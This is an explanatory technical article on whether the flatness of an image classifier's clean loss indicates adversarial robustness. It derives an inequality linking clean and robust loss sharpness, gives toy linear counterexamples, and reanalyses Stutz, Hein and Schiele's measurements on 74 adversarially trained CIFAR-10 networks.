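# Can the flatness of a model's clean loss show whether it is adversarially robust?

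## What are clean loss, robust loss and flatness?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Ordinary neural networks have very little of it. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Measuring robustness requires searching for such changes image by image, which is slow and sometimes misses them. An older line of research concerns the flatness of a network's loss, meaning how little the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. Many researchers came to regard flatness as a sign that a network performs well on new data. Measuring the flatness of the ordinary loss requires no such search, so it would be useful if this flatness also indicated robustness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization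 to Flat Minima*, reported that the flatness of the ordinary loss is a poor guide to robustness.

### Two losses

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes; 50,000 serve for training and 10,000 for testing. A network with weights w takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Its cross-entropy loss on that image, ℓ(x, y; w), is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 2.3 for a network that spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes. The average over images is the clean loss:

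L(w) = E[ ℓ(x, y; w) ]

The robust loss depends on which changes to the image count. The standard rule on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker alter every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-step scale that image files use for brightness. Write δ for the change, ‖δ‖∞ for its largest entry and ε for the limit. Then

R(w) = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

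The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate δ for each image. The attacker can also leave the image unchanged (δ = 0), so R(w) is never below L(w). The difference, G(w) = R(w) − L(w), is the loss gap. Robust error is a cruder measure, the share of test images that the network gets wrong either unchanged or after some allowed change.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) turned the robust loss into a training objective. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise R(w), and computing R(w) requires a maximisation over inputs. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the maximisation and the minimisation. For each batch, it holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging δ for every image, then holds the altered images fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. This step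 might not lower R, because a different δ may be the worst one once the weights move. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers R. Neural networks with the usual kinked activations are not smooth, and the search finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the robust training loss fell steadily. Their best-known CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

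### Searching for the worst input

That attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is still the standard way to estimate a robust loss. It starts from a random point within the allowed changes and repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + α · sign ∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; w) )

Each step changes every colour value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues set α to 2/255, so a colour value can reach the limit in four steps. They ran seven steps in training and twenty in testing.

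Any change PGD finds is an allowed one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum. To gauge how loose this bound is, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of a few images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist that gradient methods have trouble finding.

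PGD can also fail much more badly than this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the network's final scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. One published defence kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that tried to maximise the cross-entropy, but 40.22% against a wider set of attacks.

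The wider set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks:

- PGD with a self-adjusting step size, on the cross-entropy loss
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack in *RobustBench*, and they invite attacks tailored to a particular defence where AutoAttack may overestimate its robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) used the leaderboard as its source for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at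 the 8/255 limit.

AutoAttack is better than PGD for measuring robust error, but it is unsuitable for robust loss because it stops once the label flips. Suppose the network assigns an altered image a 49% probability for the correct class and 51% for a wrong one. AutoAttack stops there, at a loss of only 0.71, whereas PGD might keep increasing the loss to 5. Either result counts as one error, but PGD's contributes much more to R. Stutz and colleagues therefore use PGD (20 steps, 10 restarts) to measure robust loss and AutoAttack to measure robust error.

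### Moving the weights instead

The perturbations discussed so far change the image and keep the weights fixed. Flatness is the stability of the loss when the weights change instead. Robustness belongs with smoothness in the input, which is the stability of the loss when the pixels change. The two kinds of stability are easy to confuse because people speak of random and adversarial perturbations, draw "loss landscapes" and run PGD for both. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while even a modest network has millions of weights, and a loss that barely changes with the pixels may change a lot with the weights.

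| Quantity | Does the image move? | Do the weights move? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | no | no |
| Robust loss | yes, to the worst allowed point | no |
| Clean-loss sharpness | no | yes |
| Robust-loss sharpness | yes, to the worst allowed point | yes |

Sharpness is the number that goes with flatness: the higher it is, the less flat the loss. (Stutz and colleagues call the same number "flatness", so that in their plots a lower flatness means a flatter loss.) Let ν be a change to the weights and B a neighbourhood from which it comes. Two versions are common:

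average-case sharpness = E[ L(w + ν) ] − L(w), with ν drawn at random from B

worst-case sharpness = max over ν in B of L(w + ν) − L(w)

Replacing L with R in the same formulas gives robust-loss sharpness. Measuring it takes much more compute because the attack on the images must be rerun from scratch at every new setting of the weights. Reusing adversarial images made for the old weights would underestimate the robust loss at the new ones.

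A third measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small step

L(w + ν) − L(w) ≈ ½ νᵀHν

Within a ball of radius ρ, the worst step follows the most curved direction and raises the loss by about ½ λ ρ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A random step of length ρ raises it on average by ½ ρ² times the mean of all the eigenvalues. In a network with millions of weights, most directions are nearly flat, so the mean is a tiny fraction of the maximum. Experimenters can therefore use large neighbourhoods to measure average-case sharpness but need very small ones for worst-case sharpness.

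### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The argument for flat minima is simple. Training finds a low point of the loss on the training images, but the loss on new images is a slightly different surface, with its low point a little to one side. If a network has a single weight w and a training loss of ½cw², and the test loss has the same shape shifted by 0.1, then the loss at the training minimum is ½c(0.1)² higher on new images than on the training images. That difference is 0.005 at a flat minimum with curvature c = 1, and 0.5 at a sharp one with c = 100.

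The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. It drew renewed attention when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found, in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima and produce models that generalise worse than those trained with small batches. Later methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), deliberately seek flat minima. But in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) looked mostly at transformers and found that sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked generalisation. Flatness is therefore an inconsistent guide even to clean accuracy.

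Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Most networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In these networks, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the sharpness without limit.

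A network with two positive weights, a and b, shows this. It outputs b · a · x for positive x and is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 1, under the squared loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, and all such pairs compute the same function. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at these points is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

Dinh and colleagues proved the general version, that any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large top eigenvalues. Rescaling can also increase worst-case sharpness over a ball of fixed radius. If it shrinks the first layer until that layer's norm equals the radius, the ball contains a network whose first layer is all zeros. That network's output is constant, so its loss is high.

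The trouble in the second case comes from the fixed radius, and the repair is to let the neighbourhood scale with the weights. Stutz and colleagues allow a perturbation ν only if, in every layer l,

‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ ξ ‖w⁽ˡ⁾‖

where ξ is a relative radius: ξ = 0.1 permits changes of up to a tenth of the layer's own size. If someone now multiplies a layer by α, the permitted changes to that layer grow by α as well. Each perturbed version of the original network has a counterpart near the rescaled one that computes the same function, so the two sharpness values are equal. In the toy network with ξ = 0.1, the product ab can reach 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 from the first solution and 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 from the second. The worst-case sharpness is 0.022 at both.

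Stutz and colleagues ran the same check on a real network, halving and doubling the weights of layers whose scale a later normalisation step cancels out. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss was 1,990 to begin with, 7,936 after halving and 505 after doubling. Robust error stayed the same. So did worst-case clean-loss sharpness in the relative neighbourhood, at 0.86 for all three. An eigenvalue quoted without regard to the scale of the weights therefore says little when one compares two models. (Relative flatness, a curvature measure for a single layer, deals with scale by multiplying it in.)

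The repair covers only the rescaling of whole layers. A limit on each layer's total norm does not compensate for scaling up the weights into a single neuron and scaling down the weights out of it. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but not as proof that a measure is sound, since large networks have many other ways to represent the same function with different weights. According to *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), invariant measures can also differ in how well they track generalisation.

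### Robust overfitting

Researchers began to study flatness in connection with robustness because of a problem with adversarial training. In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can, because performance on new images usually keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training the robust loss on test images starts to rise after a certain point, even as it keeps falling on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error under PGD was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, and had risen to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% under a perturbation limit of 4/255.

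Neither gentler learning-rate schedules nor larger or smaller networks prevented it. The best simple remedy was to stop training early and keep the weights from the best point. This alone made plain adversarial training as good as newer methods that had been presented as improvements on it. Stutz and colleagues later found that the robust loss overfit even more severely than the robust error. In their baseline, the robust loss on test images rose to about 4, well above the 2.3 of a network that gives every class equal probability, because the network gave high probability to wrong classes on the altered images.

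Robust overfitting is a failure to generalise, so the older idea linking flat and sharp valleys to generalisation might also apply to the surface R. Stutz and colleagues tested this on a large collection of adversarially trained models and found that robust-loss sharpness correlated strongly with robust loss, while clean-loss sharpness correlated with it only weakly. They wrote that flatness in the clean loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". Yet in their supplement they also point out that the robust loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, and conclude that the flatness of the two losses is "connected". They did not work out how strong a connection the bound enforces, or why they measured so little of it.

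## What follows from the fact that robust loss is never below clean loss?

Many of the more robust networks that Stutz and colleagues trained also had a fairly flat clean loss. They thought this made sense because the robust loss is an upper bound on the clean loss. But the bound alone cannot explain it, because the clean loss can still be steep beneath a flat robust loss if the loss gap, the difference between them at given weights, is large enough. Any inequality between the sharpness of the two losses therefore has to include the gap.

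### The inequality and its proof

Because the attacker may leave every image unchanged, R(w) ≥ L(w), so the gap G(w) is never negative. This holds for any weights, so it holds for a trained network and for the same network after a change ν to its weights.

Since L = R − G at any weights, the rise in the clean loss is

L(w + ν) − L(w) = [R(w + ν) − G(w + ν)] − [R(w) − G(w)]

= [R(w + ν) − R(w)] + G(w) − G(w + ν)

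This is an exact identity. The last term subtracts a number that is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right side larger:

L(w + ν) − L(w) ≤ [R(w + ν) − R(w)] + G(w)

For average-case sharpness, average both sides over the random changes ν. The gap G(w) doesn't depend on ν, so it stays as it is. For worst-case sharpness, take the ν that raises the clean loss most. The robust loss rises at this ν by no more than its largest rise anywhere in the neighbourhood. Either way,

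clean-loss sharpness ≤ robust-loss sharpness + G(w)

provided that both measurements use the same images and the same neighbourhood. If the robust-loss sharpness is 0.10 and the gap is 0.05, the clean-loss sharpness cannot exceed 0.15. A flat robust loss with a small gap therefore forces a flat clean loss.

In practice, an attack gives only a lower bound on R. The average-case inequality still holds for this estimate if the attack returns the unchanged image whenever it finds none with higher loss, because the proof only needs the estimate to be at least the clean loss at every setting of the weights. Both measurements should also use the same random draws of ν, so that sampling noise doesn't affect the comparison. Worst-case measurements require a second search, over the weights. If that search works well on the clean loss but badly on the robust loss, the measured values can violate the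 worst-case inequality even though the true values satisfy it.

### How much the inequality constrains

This result is hard to use for assessing a model because it assumes a small gap. Robust loss is clean loss plus the gap, so a model with a low clean loss and a small gap has a low robust loss. Anyone who can show that the gap is small therefore already knows that the model is robust. The inequality lets us infer a flat clean loss from robustness, but an assessor needs the reverse inference.

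The inequality is also weak in small neighbourhoods. As the radius ξ shrinks, both sharpness values go to zero, but G(w) stays the same. For a model with a gap of 4, the inequality still allows clean-loss sharpness to reach at least 4, even when the weights move by only a thousandth of their size. This matters most for worst-case sharpness, which experimenters can only measure in very small neighbourhoods.

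The inequality constrains Hessian eigenvalues, which describe the limit of tiny weight changes, only when the gap G is exactly zero. G is then at its minimum, so where the losses are smooth, the robust loss must be at least as curved as the clean loss in every direction. But a zero gap means that no allowed change to any image raises the loss. A useful classifier will hardly ever meet this condition, although a network that ignores its input does.

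### Two models on the same clean loss surface

The converse is false, because a linear classifier can have a flat clean loss with neither a flat robust loss nor a small gap between the two losses.

Suppose each example has 101 features. If its label y is +1, the first feature is 1 and each of the other hundred is 0.1; if y is −1, every feature has the opposite sign. The classifier's score w·x is a weighted sum of the features. The margin is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the two-class form of cross-entropy.

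Model A has a weight of 4 on the first feature and 0 on the rest, so its margin is 4 × 1 = 4. Model B has a weight of 0 on the first feature and 0.4 on each of the other 100, so its margin is 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4. The weight norm is 4 for A and √(100 × 0.4²) = 4 for B. Both models give the correct label a probability of 98.2%, so their clean loss is the same, ln(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.018.

They also have the same Hessian. As Opazo (2026) writes in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, the Hessian of the final layer for one cross-entropy example depends only on the predicted probabilities and the features that the layer receives. With two classes and a single weight vector it is

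H = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where p is the probability of the correct label. Here p(1 − p) is 0.0177, and the squared length of x is 1 + 100 × 0.1² = 2, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.035 for A and for B. The other hundred eigenvalues are zero.

We compute worst-case sharpness at ξ = 0.25 by treating the 101 weights as one layer, so each model's weights may move by a distance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The most damaging move points directly against yx, a vector of length √2, and lowers the margin from 4 to 2.586. This raises the clean loss to 0.0726, so the clean-loss sharpness is 0.0545 for both models.

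This agreement arises because a change ν to the weights gives the same new margin, 4 + y(ν·x), whether it starts from A or from B. The clean loss around A is therefore the same function of ν as the clean loss around B, and the two neighbourhoods have the same radius. So average-case sharpness must also agree, as must any other measure that depends only on how the clean loss varies within this ball.

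Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.2. Changing feature i by δᵢ moves the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker moves every feature by the full 0.2 in whichever direction hurts. The total damage to the margin is 0.2‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the same formula for a general limit c. For one example, the robust loss is

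ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + c‖w‖₁))

For A, ‖w‖₁ is 4, so the robust margin is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the robust loss is 0.040. For B, ‖w‖₁ is 40, so the robust margin is 4 − 8 = −4 and the robust loss is 4.02. A still classifies every attacked example correctly, while B misclassifies all of them. The attack changes each of B's hundred small features from 0.1y to −0.1y, the value it has in the opposite class, but can only reduce A's single useful feature from 1 to 0.8.

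The zero eigenvalues help explain why the clean loss doesn't reflect a difference this large. Moving the weights in a straight line from A to B keeps the margin at 4, so the clean loss stays constant. Meanwhile ‖w‖₁ grows from 4 to 40, and the robust margin falls below zero a little before the halfway point. The same flat region of the clean loss therefore contains both a robust model, A, and a fragile one, B.

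### Checking the inequality on A and B

The robust-loss sharpness of these models can be worked out by hand too, because the robust margin is linear in the weights as long as no weight changes sign. Searching over all the sign patterns in the same neighbourhood of radius 1 gives these values:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust loss | 0.040 | 4.018 |
| Loss gap | 0.022 | 4.000 |
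| Worst-case clean-loss sharpness | 0.0545 | 0.0545 |
| Worst-case robust-loss sharpness | 0.607 | 1.548 |
| Largest clean-loss sharpness the inequality allows | 0.629 | 5.548 |

The inequality holds for both models by a wide margin. For B, the upper bound is about a hundred times the actual value. Most of that gap comes from dropping the term G(w + ν), since a fragile model usually stays fragile after a moderate change to its weights.

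Even for the robust model A, the robust loss is about eleven times as sharp as the clean loss. The worst weight change for A's robust loss puts a weight of roughly −0.1 on each of the hundred small features. Together these weights add 9.7 to ‖w‖₁, and the attacker can exploit all of them. So a flat clean loss does not imply a flat robust loss, even when the gap is close to zero.

Seeing this effect requires rerunning the attack at the new weights. Feng and Paudice instead hold the adversarial examples fixed when they compute sharpness, and describe this as standard practice, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. In the example, an attack on the original A moves only the first feature, since the others have no weight. With those old adversarial examples, the robust-loss sharpness of A is 0.097 instead of 0.607. The proof of the inequality doesn't cover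 this kind of measurement either, because adversarial examples made for the old weights may be harmless at the new ones, and the loss on them could then be lower than the clean loss.

The two losses can even move in opposite directions. Shrinking all of B's weights by a quarter is a change of norm 1, so it lies within the neighbourhood. The clean margin drops from 4 to 3, which raises the clean loss by 0.030. The robust margin improves from −4 to −3, and the robust loss falls by 0.970. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3, and the exact identity balances: 0.030 = −0.970 + 4 − 3. (Larger weights push the two losses apart in the same way.)

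### Can a different measure separate them?

However strict the threshold for "flat", a flat clean loss puts no upper limit on the gap between robust and clean loss. If we replace the hundred small features with 10,000 features of size 0.01 and give B a weight of 0.04 on each, the margin, the norm of the weights and the length of x stay the same, and so does every clean-loss sharpness computed above. But ‖w‖₁ is now 400, so the robust margin is 4 − 80 = −76 and the robust loss is 76.

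Flatness still doesn't show which model is robust if the ball is replaced by a neighbourhood that leaves zero weights unchanged. Suppose each weight may move by at most a quarter of its own size. In the worst case, A's single weight falls from 4 to 3 and each of B's hundred weights falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so both margins drop to 3 and the models are tied again. If the changes are random and independent within these limits, the fragile model, B, appears flatter, because the changes to its hundred weights mostly cancel out, while nothing cancels the change to A's one weight.

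Relative flatness doesn't distinguish A from B either. For a two-class linear model, it is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues multiplied by the squared norm of the weights, which is 0.035 × 16 ≈ 0.57 for both. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that flatness implies local but not global robustness. The example is compatible with a local guarantee, because both models withstand every change below 0.1 per feature. Only A withstands larger changes, as long as they stay below 1 per feature.

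### A sharp clean loss on a robust model

Read from right to left, the inequality gives a lower bound:

robust-loss sharpness + G(w) ≥ clean-loss sharpness

If the clean loss is sharp, then the robust loss is sharp or the gap between robust and clean loss is large, because at least one of the two must be at least half the clean-loss sharpness. The clean loss alone does not show which. The difference matters to an assessor because a large gap means that attacks raise the loss of the model as it stands, whereas robust-loss sharpness measures how much the robust loss would rise at other weights, which may never be used.

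Adding two layers after Model A can make it look sharp without changing its robustness. Each layer multiplies the score by a single weight, set to 1, so the new model gives every input, attacked or not, the same score as before. Its clean loss is still 0.018 and its robust loss is still 0.040.

The relative neighbourhood allows each layer to move by a quarter of its own norm, so now three layers can move at once. The worst change to the original weights lowers the margin to 2.586, as before, and each new weight can fall to 0.75. The margin becomes

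0.75 × 0.75 × 2.586 = 1.455

and the clean loss there is 0.210. The clean-loss sharpness has gone from 0.0545 to 0.192, about three and a half times its earlier value. The largest Hessian eigenvalue has grown even more, from 0.035 to 0.516. With ten added layers in place of two, the sharpness would be 0.605.

Because the gap is only 0.022, a clean-loss sharpness of 0.192 means that the robust-loss sharpness must be at least 0.170. It is actually 0.627, compared with 0.607 without the added layers. The sharp clean loss correctly indicates a sharp robust loss here, but the model's robust error is still zero. Anyone who chose between the extended A and the plain B by the flatness of their clean losses would pick B, which fails on every attacked example.

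The relative neighbourhood cancels out the rescaling of whole layers, but it doesn't help here because it also allows the weights of each added layer to change.

Worst-case clean-loss sharpness can also be increased without extra layers. The last layer of a network with several classes has one row of weights per class, and adding the same vector to every row changes all the class scores by the same amount. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so every prediction stays the same. The clean loss has exactly the same shape around the new weights as it had around the old ones. But the layer's norm has changed, and the neighbourhood's radius is a fixed fraction of that norm. Adding a large enough vector makes the radius as large as one likes, and the worst-case sharpness grows with it.

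Opazo proved a similar result for an easier-to-compute upper bound that researchers use in place of relative flatness. Adding the same vector to every row can increase this bound without limit, although the exact relative flatness doesn't change. The bound can increase substantially even when the vector isn't artificially large. Statisticians often set the weights of one reference class to zero, which doesn't change any predictions. Opazo showed that this convention doubles the bound on average over the possible reference classes, compared with weights that average to zero across classes. Subtracting the average row from every row before measuring removes this particular ambiguity.

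The clean loss can also be sharp when the gap is large and the robust loss is comparatively flat. For example, shrinking B's weights raises the clean loss and lowers the robust loss. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with weights clipped to at most 0.005 in size, and its average-case sharpness was 0.74 on the clean loss but only 0.41 on the robust loss. Without the gap term, the inequality would be false for this network.

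## What did the experiment on adversarially trained models find?

The inequality allows a network with a flat clean loss to be either robust or fragile, so only measurements can show how flatness and robustness are related in practice. Stutz and colleagues trained the same network in dozens of ways and measured the robustness and flatness of each version. They mainly studied the flatness of the robust loss, and reported their results on the clean loss mostly in the supplement, in a few paragraphs and two columns of a large table.

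### One network, 74 ways to train it

Every network in the collection is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The baseline uses plain adversarial training. It goes through the training images 150 times, with seven steps of PGD at the usual limit of 8/255, and cuts the learning rate to a tenth after passes 60, 90 and 120. The other networks depart from this recipe in some way:

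- **Training objective.** TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on an image and on its attacked version. MART puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong. AT-AWP perturbs the weights adversarially as well as the images.
- **Data.** One network sees additional unlabelled photographs, with labels guessed by another model. Others train on heavily distorted images, or must also work out how far an image has been rotated.
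- **Methods known for flattening the clean loss.** These are Entropy-SGD, averaging the weights over the course of training, and clipping every weight to a small range.
- **Ordinary settings.** These include the learning rate, the batch size, the activation function, random errors in the labels, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.
- **Strength of the training attack.** Some networks train against more PGD steps and some against fewer.

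Stutz, Hein and Schiele list 74 networks in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, counting each setting of a method separately. By default, they used the weights from the end of training, even where stopping earlier would have given a more robust network.

They evaluated each network on the first 1,000 test images. To measure average-case sharpness, they drew ten random weight changes for every batch of 128 images at ξ = 0.5, so each layer could move by up to half its own norm. They measured the clean loss on the original images, and the robust loss after running a new 20-step attack for each weight change. To measure worst-case robust-loss sharpness, they adjusted the weights and the images together for 20 steps and kept the worst of ten attempts, using a neighbourhood more than a hundred times smaller than for the random changes.

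The measurements of sharpness and robust error are both somewhat noisy. The baseline and its two rescaled copies compute essentially the same function and should have the same sharpness, but the measured average-case sharpness of the robust loss was 1.21 for the baseline, 1.27 with its weights doubled and 1.36 with them halved. With 1,000 images, a robust error near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Small differences between two networks therefore mean little, but a ten-point difference in robust error is too large to be noise.

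### The correlations

Stutz and colleagues summarised the collection with Pearson correlations, which are 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They compared sharpness with robust loss, measured on test images:

| Sharpness measure | Correlation with robust loss |
|---|---|
| Robust loss, average case | 0.85 |
| Robust loss, worst case | 0.54 |
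| Clean loss, average case | 0.27 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is 72% for average-case robust-loss sharpness and 7% for average-case clean-loss sharpness. Networks with a flatter clean loss tended to have a lower robust loss, but the tendency was slight.

They plotted worst-case clean-loss sharpness against robust loss and saw no clear relationship, though they gave no coefficient for it. Many of the methods that improved robustness gave a fairly flat clean loss, but so did some methods that didn't improve it. They concluded that clean-loss flatness is "not discriminative enough to clearly distinguish between robust and less robust models".

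### Equally flat, not equally robust

Individual networks from the supplement show what this means for someone who has only the clean loss. Both sharpness columns give average-case values at ξ = 0.5.

| Training method | Clean-loss sharpness | Robust-loss sharpness | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.12 | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| Attack stopped at the first mistake (PGD-7-0) | 0.11 | 1.28 | 65.7% |
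| Learning rate in two cycles | 0.09 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 62.9% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 56.7% |
| Baseline | 0.21 | 1.22 | 62.8% |
| Weights clipped at 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 56.5% |
| No weight decay | 0.66 | 2.53 | 65.7% |

Of the 74 networks, the one trained with extra unlabelled images is the most robust. PGD-7-0 has an equally flat clean loss but is among the five least robust. The clipped network has the sharpest clean loss of all 74, yet it is about six points more robust than the baseline. Ranking these three networks by clean-loss flatness would put the clipped network last, even though it is more robust than PGD-7-0.

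Robust-loss sharpness separates most, but not all, of these pairs much better. The networks trained with a constant and a cyclic learning rate differ by more than nine points in robust error, but their robust-loss sharpness is 0.44 and 0.35, a difference within the noise seen in the rescaled copies.

In Stutz and colleagues' measurements, tighter weight clipping made the clean loss sharper, at least in the average case. Sharpness was 0.32 with a limit of 0.025, 0.66 with a limit of 0.01 and 0.74 with a limit of 0.005. Robust error fell as the limit tightened, from 60.4% to 59.6% to 56.5%. The increase in sharpness is odd because they included clipping on the basis of earlier work that had found it makes the clean loss flatter.

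### Weaker attacks, flatter clean loss

PGD-7-0 belongs to a series of models that shows the same thing more systematically. Normal adversarial training runs all seven PGD steps on every image. In this series, the attack stops early, a fixed number of steps after the network first misclassifies the image, so that the network trains on less extreme adversarial images. With zero extra steps, as in PGD-7-0, the attack ends as soon as it succeeds, and images that the network already gets wrong are not attacked.

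| Steps after the first mistake | Clean error | Clean-loss sharpness | Robust loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.2% | 0.17 | 3.03 | 63.3% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 0.14 | 3.20 | 65.9% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 0.13 | 3.30 | 67.1% |
| 0 | 14.7% | 0.11 | 3.43 | 65.7% |

As the training attack gets weaker, the network becomes more accurate on clean images and its clean loss becomes flatter. Its robust loss rises at every step, and its robust error also rises, except at the last step. Within this series, a flatter clean loss goes with less robustness, the opposite of the tendency in the whole collection.

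The baseline, with its full attack, has a clean-loss sharpness of 0.21 and a robust error of 62.8%. Both values extend the series at the strong end. Its robust loss of 3.91 doesn't fit the series, because it is higher than that of any network in the table even though the baseline withstands slightly more attacks.

Robust loss and robust error can disagree like this because cross-entropy depends on confidence. When the robust loss is above 2.3, the level of random guessing, making the network less sure of its wrong answers lowers the loss without correcting any of them. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering robust loss had little effect on robust error until the loss fell below about 2.3, after which further decreases reduced the error directly. This is partly why they preferred robust loss for their correlations.

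### How much depends on two networks

A few outliers can change a Pearson coefficient a lot. Most of the 74 networks have a clean-loss sharpness between 0.07 and 0.34. Six are above that range, including the two networks with weights clipped at 0.005 and 0.01, which have a very sharp clean loss and a low robust loss.

The supplement lists every network, so the coefficients can be recalculated with and without these two. The table also includes correlations with robust error, which matters more to most assessors:

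| Average-case measure | Robust loss, all 74 | Robust loss, 72 | Robust error, all 74 | Robust error, 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-loss sharpness | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Robust-loss sharpness | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(The 0.28 differs from the published 0.27 only because the listed values are rounded.)

Two of the 74 networks lower the correlation from 0.48 to 0.28. The other four networks with very sharp clean losses are all fragile and raise the correlation, which would be 0.17 if they were left out and the first two kept. A rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme values because it uses only the order of the networks. It is 0.51 between clean-loss sharpness and robust loss, while Stutz and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.87 between robust-loss sharpness and robust loss.

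So clean-loss flatness and robustness are more closely related in most of the collection than one would expect from the overall correlation of 0.27. A correlation around 0.5 is moderate, and it means clean-loss flatness carries some information about robustness here. For robust error, robust-loss sharpness also has a smaller advantage than one would expect from the headline numbers. Its correlation is 0.65, compared with 0.35 for clean-loss flatness, or 0.50 without the two clipped networks.

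Even so, clean-loss flatness is not a reliable way to judge whether a single network is robust. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The clipped networks also can't be dismissed as measurement errors, because clipping is a published technique. Someone who measured only the clean loss of a clipped network would reach the wrong conclusion about its robustness.

### Hessian eigenvalues

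The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss did no better. Earlier work by Yao and colleagues had linked large eigenvalues to poor robustness, so Stutz and colleagues computed it for nine of their networks and for two rescaled copies of the baseline:

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 389 | 57.1% |
| Baseline, weights doubled | 505 | 62.8% |
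| Adam optimiser | 540 | 57.5% |
| TRADES | 947 | 56.7% |
| AT-AWP | 1,200 | 54.3% |
| MART | 1,285 | 61.0% |
| Baseline | 1,990 | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 2,484 | 61.2% |
| Batch size 8 | 3,132 | 58.2% |
| Entropy-SGD | 5,773 | 58.6% |
| Baseline, weights halved | 7,936 | 62.8% |

AT-AWP, the network with the lowest robust error, has an eigenvalue near the middle of the collection. Entropy-SGD's eigenvalue is almost three times the baseline's, yet its robust error is lower. Its average-case clean-loss sharpness, however, is only 0.09, among the lowest in the collection. The two measures can differ because the eigenvalue reflects only the most curved direction.

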